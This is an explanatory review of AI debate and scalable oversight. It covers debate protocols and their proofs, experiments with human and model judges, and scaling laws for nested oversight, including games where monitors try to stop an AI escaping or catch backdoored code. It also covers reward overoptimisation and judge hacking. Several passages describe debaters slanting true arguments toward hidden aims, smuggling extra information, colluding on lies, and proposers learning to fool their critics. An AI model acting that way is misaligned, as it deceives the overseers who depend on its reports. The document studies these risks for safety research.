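Li and colleagues explain that the original theorem requires Bob to work out which part of Alice's argument is wrong. This may take far more computation than Alice needed to write the argument. The difficulty does not appear in the theorem because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, and such a debater could test all 1,000 functions.

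### Making both sides follow the same procedure

One reply is to allow only arguments that Bob can reproduce. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. The protocols also allow procedures that involve chance, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. In the original debate, Alice could choose a convenient outcome each time the procedure called for a random one. Every step would look plausible, although the final result was extremely unlikely.

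Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the rules of one version. Alice claims that a procedure M, which may ask for human judgements along the way, answers yes with probability at least 2/3. She writes out a run of M one bit at a time:

1. Alice estimates the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits.
2. The two sides generate a random number each, between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop any whole part.
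3. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate and declare that Alice's estimate is wrong. The judge then samples that one step many times and decides who is right.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the answer. Alice can't choose a convenient outcome because the combined number is uniformly random as long as either number is random and independent of the other. Bob can work through the same steps and stop at the first estimate that differs from his own, so he doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw. If yes is the right answer, Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever Bob does.

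The proof requires that small errors in the individual probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. A constant K measures this effect, and the number of samples needed for a disputed step grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published formula requires about 20 million samples. Researchers rarely try to keep constant factors small in proofs of this kind, but if the disputed step is a human judgement, nobody could collect that many samples.

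A more basic limit is that the debaters must be able to run the whole procedure. It is reasonable to assume they can for a long calculation that an AI system can complete and a person can't, but not for a tree of arguments in which every claim depends on 99 others over three levels. Such a tree has 99³, or 970,299, end points. Li and colleagues point out that the judge would need to check only one of them, but the debaters' work would still grow with the size of the tree.

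### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different approach to obfuscated arguments, called *prover-estimator debate*. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then challenges one of his probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example of the 1,000 functions, Bob can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. Together, these probabilities make Alice's conclusion doubtful, and Bob doesn't have to find the broken function.

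But Bob could give the same answers even if all 1,000 functions worked, and an honest Alice would struggle to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims do not change the conclusion.

Even then, according to Li and colleagues, its guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that Bob has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might use, and that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues' own protocol, published in October 2026, handles the same class of problems without either weakness.

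In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose she says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false claim. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of papers.

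| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest she must have misreported | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

With 50 papers, one false claim is enough to create a false majority, so Bob would have to check nearly all of them. The protocol forbids arguments that depend so heavily on a single claim, and Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that hers does.

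Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Call a set of claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, choosing the smallest total weight for which the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. That total is ρ, and Bob picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers form a critical set. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

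If 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion requires all n claims to be true, ρ is n.

Alice may have to defend her claim about a paper with further claims, and so on for d levels. At the last level, the judge checks one claim. Bob's chance of staying with a false claim all the way down is at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. Running the debate 293 times would catch a false conclusion with 99% probability, so the judge would check 293 claims instead of 970,299. An honest Alice wins every run, whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* on each question separately, meaning that a debater can follow it without predicting the opponent.

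This guarantee assumes a perfect judge. When the debate is repeated many times, even rare errors by the judge can make an honest debater lose. If the judge rejects a true claim 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. As with repeated critic calls, the remedy is to allow some losses, which requires more runs.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with depth. Alice's total for the ledger is right only if both of her subtotals are right, so ρ is 2 at each split, and there are ten levels. If Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he is guaranteed only a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of reaching a false number. He could do equally well by picking a line at random, because the halving procedure is efficient only when he knows which half contains the error.

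Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the checker can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. When every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε. In the three-level example, 99% reliability requires at least 63 judgements. Like the earlier bound on β − γ, the proof compares two worlds. For any true conclusion, there is another world in which the conclusion is false but the human judgements differ only where the checker seldom looks. After m judgements, the checker's chance of accepting the conclusion can differ between the two worlds by at most m/ρᵈ.

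The stability condition excludes many good arguments. A mathematical proof fails if any of its steps fails, so its sensitivity is the number of steps. The argument about 1,000 functions has the same problem. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers supported Alice, she would be right and still lose under a strict limit on ρ. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgements, since a conclusion that one such judgement could overturn deserves suspicion. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges should reward a debater who successfully argues that the debate can't settle the question. In the 50-paper case, that would be a better result than a false victory for either side.

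### How much the judge has to read

Human time is usually the scarcest resource in a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. The debate can be far longer than the part the judge must read.

Their main method is *cross-examination*. Alice writes out every step of a computation at once, and Bob either accepts it or points to one wrong step. For the ledger, Alice would write 1,024 running totals, each equal to the previous total plus the next number. The judge would check only the addition that produced the total Bob disputed, instead of ten additions.

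The general result treats the computation as a circuit of s simple gates, each with two input bits and one output bit. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, then that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. The debaters can also apply the method to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the computation that a judge would perform on an ordinary debate, and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those it can decide when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The result covers PSPACE, extended to give the judge some fixed advice for each question length.

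The judge can't read much less than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before it, can read from at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates, so if all n bits of the question can affect the answer, ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the lower limit. If the judge's computation takes n² gates for a question of n bits, their formula gives 43 queries, which is still very few.

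Counting bits doesn't measure how hard they are to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first error is in Lemma 23.8. The judge knows none of the terms in the lemma. The debaters would have to reduce the dispute to a logical inference that the judge could check without knowing what the words mean, and it isn't obvious that people do this reliably. The query results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. It is still unknown whether the same savings are possible for limited debaters, who may be unable to find the wrong gate.

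### Choosing among true arguments

Even a debate that always ends in the right verdict can have harmful effects. A debater usually has many honest ways to win, and the rules leave it free to choose among them. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this freedom to pursue a second aim while still performing well enough at its official task. It might select or order true statements to influence the judge's opinion on another matter. For example, Alice could defend a sound patch with accurate evidence chosen to make the maintainer distrust a rival tool.

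In their model, the second aim is to convey information that the task doesn't require. The amount in each round can be small, but it can add up over a long debate. They propose having the cross-examiner look for a consistent slant across several rounds instead of checking each statement separately. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and debaters can still convey some extra information.

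### When people make mistakes while checking

Most proofs about debate treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. If the judge misreads line 613, 150 is the true number by that definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on human judgement, and that a person may make mistakes when checking. They study one model defending a claim to one person, without an opposing debater. The person asks for details and checks them, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

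A true claim is accepted if, at every check, the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, so its chance of acceptance is at least the product of those chances across all the checks. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose a random test exposes a false claim half the time, as a well-known test for errors in matrix multiplication does. Suppose also that the model always answers adequately and the person does each check correctly 95% of the time.

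| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

If the overseer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, no number of these checks is enough. Raising the person's accuracy to 99% would make five checks enough. Zhang and colleagues show that breaking a review into smaller checks can achieve this if each check becomes easy enough, although the person then has less time and attention for each one.

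Their guarantees depend on a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check, whatever the model says. Choosing at random what to check can provide such a limit for a timetable or a calculation, but it is much less clear what would provide one for a question of taste or a long-term plan.

### Learning the honest strategy

A winning honest strategy is of little use if training doesn't find it. In *debate-based learning*, the debaters start without knowing which arguments the judge will accept and must learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* how this can go wrong even with a perfect judge.

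In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Alice can use either of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer however Bob replies. The other leads the judge to give whatever answer Bob names. Alice knows neither the true answer nor which argument is decisive. She starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them as long as she wins, and tries a new combination when she loses.

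Suppose Bob always names the same answer as Alice. With probability 1/4, she starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. She then wins every round and never learns the truth. If Bob always names the opposite answer, she loses with every pair of answer and argument except the right one, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Bob's foolish strategy counts as optimal if the aim is to minimise his worst-case losses. If Alice always has the right answer and the decisive argument, Bob loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies have the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising *regret* instead, which counts only the losses Bob could have avoided. This makes him challenge every answer he might be able to refute.

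Minimising regret doesn't solve the problem in general. In another example, opposing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers consider training debaters to cooperate. But their cooperative model assumes both debaters want to find the right answer, and if the overseer could rely on that, there would be much less need for a debate. Irving and colleagues made the game competitive because two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a lie.

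Each wrong verdict by the judge can cause several mistakes by debaters who are still learning. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after most rounds, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to about the rate of wrong feedback. Debaters see only the judge's verdict on an argument, never the correct answer, so their error rate may stay well above the judge's.

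Training may also find a good strategy but not keep it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning assurance that training tries enough strategies, as well as good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Even with these, its argument covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster and continued training can correct errors as they appear.

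## What have debate experiments with people and models found?

The proofs about debate assume debaters who play perfectly and a judge who can settle the last point in dispute. Researchers have run debates with ordinary people and language models. In some experiments, judges who read a debate became much more accurate, while in others the debate made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers did not train the debating models on the judges' verdicts in any of these studies, so the results are weak evidence about models that have learned to exploit a judge's mistakes.

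### Debates about a text

Several early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for the right answer to each question and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with short quotations from the story. Then 194 judges chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Judges who also saw the quotations were more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

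The two arguments did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem, so the same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges with only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few judges the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

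In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed the design by letting the debaters read the text but hiding it from the judge. Debate now led to better verdicts than consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 when strong language models debated before weaker judges, and also found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts. Human judges in that experiment were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

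Hiding the text from the judge changes what the experiment measures. In one question, the judge must decide what an alien ship is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story has almost no evidence either way, so the distance T between the two situations is close to zero. An honest debater can increase T by quoting the ship's plea that its masters will be displeased if a passenger is hurt. The judge may then choose correctly without having become any better at weighing arguments, because the debate supplied a decisive sentence. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. The benefit of bare quotations in the single-turn experiment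 fits this explanation.

Retrieving evidence is still useful when the debaters know more than the overseer. But an overseer may have all the evidence yet be unable to follow the reasoning, and hidden-text experiments provide little information about that case.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with weaker models judging debates about mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the hidden-text experiments. Judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone, and debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

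### People judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. It used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each question offered one true and one false statement, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

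Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these answers to give each group roughly equal numbers of people who started with the right belief and the wrong one. Each person then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The consultant argued for the true statement in half of the sessions. The study reports 507 human decisions, although the published group sizes add up to 493.

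The table shows the accuracy of the first and second choices. People in the last two groups made their second choice before discussing the question. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Before | After | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 |
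| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The paper's main result is the gain of 16 percentage points in the first row. Its p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, is about 0.003 before correcting for the study's many comparisons and 0.028 after.

The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so people guessing again at random would have raised its score. This can't easily explain the whole gain, because 19 of the 23 people who switched moved to the right answer, and only about 14 would have if they had been a random sample of the group. But the final score of 57.6% among 92 people is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that people judge such debates better than chance.

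Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among the 324 people in all three groups that read a debate, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This combined gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than sixteen.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because only 80 people tried consultancy. Final accuracy was 58.6% with debate and 48.75% with consultancy, but a gap that large would appear in about one experiment in nine even if both methods led to the same accuracy. The difference in confidence is clearer. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy stayed about the same. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

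People who started with the wrong general belief gained most from the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among people who started with the right belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own after correction.

### How much the choice of topics matters

Carro and colleagues wanted statements that were definitely true or false, but about which people's beliefs were weak enough to change. They wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the ten fields checked them. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs is labeled true, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

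In all ten topics, the true belief is also that people have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false belief is that they haven't, so anyone inclined to believe in technological progress would have an advantage throughout. The experiment doesn't include topics where the impressive claim is false, such as a claim to have found a cure that doesn't exist. Debate might mislead people more often on such topics.

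The rules also made lying harder than usual, because each debater's arguments had to be consistent with the general belief behind its statement. In a debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, one side could point out that Concorde had carried passengers, while the other had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A dishonest debater who could choose what to lie about would admit that Concorde existed and lie about something less famous.

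To test whether a debate also helps people answer other questions on the same topic, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people a different question after the debate. These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% is not significantly better than chance.

### The same debates with model judges

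Language models judged the same debates without instructions about what to believe. Each question appeared twice so that the debaters could swap positions.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
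| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

With debate, GPT-5.2 gained 11 correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12, out of fewer than 200 each. Only the gain is significant after correction, but the two changes are about the same size, and the uncorrected p-value for Sonnet's loss is about 0.017. Debate can lower a model's accuracy as well as raise it. Gemma, a small open model, clearly got worse and ended up no better than chance. Consultancy also lowered Sonnet's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

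Most of the models were much more accurate than the people, even after a harmful debate. Sonnet reached 79%, while people reached 58.6%. The models had probably seen the facts in their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate. An overseer who wanted correct answers to these particular questions would do better to ask GPT-5.2 directly than to show a person a debate.

The researchers also tried to give models wrong beliefs by instruction, so that the debate would have mistakes to correct. Sonnet's answers moved further toward whichever belief it had been given. After the debate, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. The instructions told the model to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons,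 so the results may reflect how each model balances conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs evidence.

### Panels of people and panels of models

After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested group voting by forming 72 groups of three from human participants who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain from before to after the debate had a p-value of 0.028 with both voting methods.

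Most of this 19-point rise comes from the debate, since the researchers used voting both before and after it. To see what voting adds, we can compare the groups' 62.5% with the 58.6% for individuals after a debate. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

With p at 0.586, this is 62.8%, almost exactly the observed figure. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, so voting could only lower accuracy. Weighting by confidence did better in only two groups out of 72, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

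Talking to each other after the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This suggests that an overseer with three people available would use their time better by having them vote independently than by having them discuss the debate.

Larger panels of models did not help either. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted by simple majority, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time after the debate and panels of seven 56.3%, which is not a significant difference. This is largely because Carro and colleagues gave most judges a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half, so judges who kept their beliefs would score near 50% however many there were. The experiment is therefore a weak test of panels whose members hold their own views.

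In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit could come from the variety of models or of backgrounds.

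### When people already have a view

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it, and had them judge factual claims, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant and had access to reference sources. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

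Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The difference was larger for people with mainstream views, who reached 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics reached 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper emphasises that debate helps the mainstream group more, but its test of whether the benefit differs between the groups has a p-value of 0.13. Each person also took part in several sessions, so the sessions provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

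People with mainstream views did badly with consultancy because consultants arguing for the wrong answer often talked them out of the right one. This happened in 46 of the 76 sessions where a person who had the right answer faced such a consultant. Across all sessions, including those where the consultant argued for the right answer, they switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

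The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. The published figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it didn't. If the consultant is right with probability h, and people trust it to the same degree, the judges' accuracy is about

0.37 + 0.47h.

This equals debate's 70% when h is about 0.7, so a consultant who argued for the right answer more often than that would have helped these judges more than a debate did. Both this experiment and Carro and colleagues' used a consultant who was right half the time. That makes for a fair contest between two assigned positions but gives little evidence about an honest adviser who is usually right.

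### When the gap in ability grows

A judge who can handle today's models may not cope with stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder. They had up to 14 models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and wins by choosing the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to notice a hidden malfunction in a program. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer among them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional AI system from escaping.

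The method borrows *Elo ratings* from chess. Each model gets one rating as overseer, E_G, and another as opponent, E_H, chosen so that the overseer's predicted chance of winning,

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

matches the observed results as closely as possible. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines showing how each game rating changes with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

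They also considered *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This works only if every step succeeds. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them in general ability, the overseer at each of the two steps has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of winning, so the chance of winning both is 58%. With three steps, the chance of winning all of them falls to 56%. If the overseer has no advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, adding steps only lowers the overall chance of success.

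The last column gives the estimated chance of success for the best number of steps when the target model is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

| Game | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
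| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AI stays level | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right in 50% of debates. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the two debaters argue against each other, so greater skill helps both sides.

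All four rates are for models 400 points apart, but the tested models spanned only 274 points. The rates therefore come from extending the fitted lines, which assumes that the trends stay straight. The debate results also rest on just 20 questions from each of four collections, and in one collection, judges with more general ability did barely better. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers. The trend could change if models learned to hide backdoors better.

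### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information judges already had. Debate helped people who could not see the story or had never heard of mirror molecules, but it did little for readers who had the story in front of them or for models that already knew the facts. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also had sources that the judges lacked. But Elasky and colleagues found gains on code and puzzles where the judge could see the whole problem, so supplying missing facts can't be the only way debate helps.

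The difference in ability between judge and debater is a less convincing explanation. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, and Carro and colleagues note that Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and the small open models too far behind. By that reasoning, people should have gained least, because they were presumably furthest behind the debaters, but they gained clearly. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 also started from almost the same accuracy and read the same debates, but their accuracy moved in opposite directions. Reviewing how each reached its verdicts, as Elasky and colleagues did for their judges, might show whether GPT-5.2 checked the arguments while Sonnet 4 judged them only by how they sounded.

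The two studies of prior beliefs also found different effects on model judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 opinions of each human participant, its accuracy after a debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reached only 60.9% with assigned beliefs, compared with 84.8% without them. Part of the reason is that the beliefs Carro and colleagues assigned largely determined the models' initial answers, with models choosing the matching statement 87% of the time before the debate. Opinions about COVID-19 had much less influence on initial answers, since human sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. This explains why assigned beliefs did less harm in Rahman and colleagues' study, but not why they made GPT-4o more accurate.

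## What happens when the proposer is trained against its critic?

Nobody trained the debaters in those experiments to win, so they could not learn what each judge tends to miss. A proposer trained with RLAIF can learn what its critic tends to miss, and it earns the same reward for an unsound proposal that the critic accepts as for a sound one.

The critic in the earlier example accepts 95% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. When half of all proposals are sound, 95% of those it approves are sound. If training the proposer raises the critic's acceptance of unsound proposals to 50% and changes nothing else, that share falls to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.25), or 66%. The critic is still the same model with the same instructions, but its old error rate no longer applies because the proposer now makes different mistakes.

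To see how this can happen, suppose the critic approves every patch with a fault downstream of the edited function and rejects all other unsound patches. The proposer starts out producing 20 sound patches for every one with a downstream fault. In each round of training, developers keep the approved patches and train the proposer to produce the same mix. If the critic also rejects 5% of the sound patches in each round, the ratio of sound patches to those with a downstream fault after n rounds is 20 × 0.95ⁿ to 1.

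| Rounds of training | Patches approved | Patches sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 96% | 88% |
| 59 | 98% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 11% |

The first round removes every flaw the critic can see, so training against an imperfect critic can be worthwhile. Every later round makes the proposer worse. The approval rate never falls, so developers who saw only that column would think the proposer was still improving. Real training can go wrong faster than this, because a proposer can also develop flaws it didn't have at the start.

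### When a higher score stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a proposer against a small model and scored the results with the gold model.

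To measure how far the proposer had moved from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two systems give the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Let d be its square root. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score changed by

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores.

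Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, and true quality rises by only

Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of score. If the two vary equally, half of every gain is real. That is disappointing, but the true quality still goes up. For it to go down, the reward model's errors must behave differently, for example by becoming more common among the highest-scoring answers.

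A common safeguard is to penalise the proposer for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early requires a way to tell when the gold score has peaked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies often did not examine how far a given set of preference data allows a proposer to move.

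### Searching until something passes

Search can exploit a checker's mistakes even without training. A programmer might ask a model for new solutions until one passes the tests. Each extra attempt makes a pass more likely but doesn't change the probability that a passing solution to that task is sound.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming tasks, using the original tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set to judge whether solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. As a result, some weak models given unlimited attempts would still be less accurate than GPT-4o given one.

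The researchers also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero when the penalty for a false pass exceeded the value of a correct solution. Tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, and on these a pass is more likely to be false. If 1% of attempts at a hard task are sound and 4% are unsound but pass, the first pass is sound only 20% of the time. If the penalty for a false pass is 1, that first pass is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so giving up would be better.

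### Answers that convince without being right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clear example of judge hacking in a language model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to favour the answers it accepted. Zhou required a format that suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

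The wrong answers became more convincing to other judges too, although none of those judges had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

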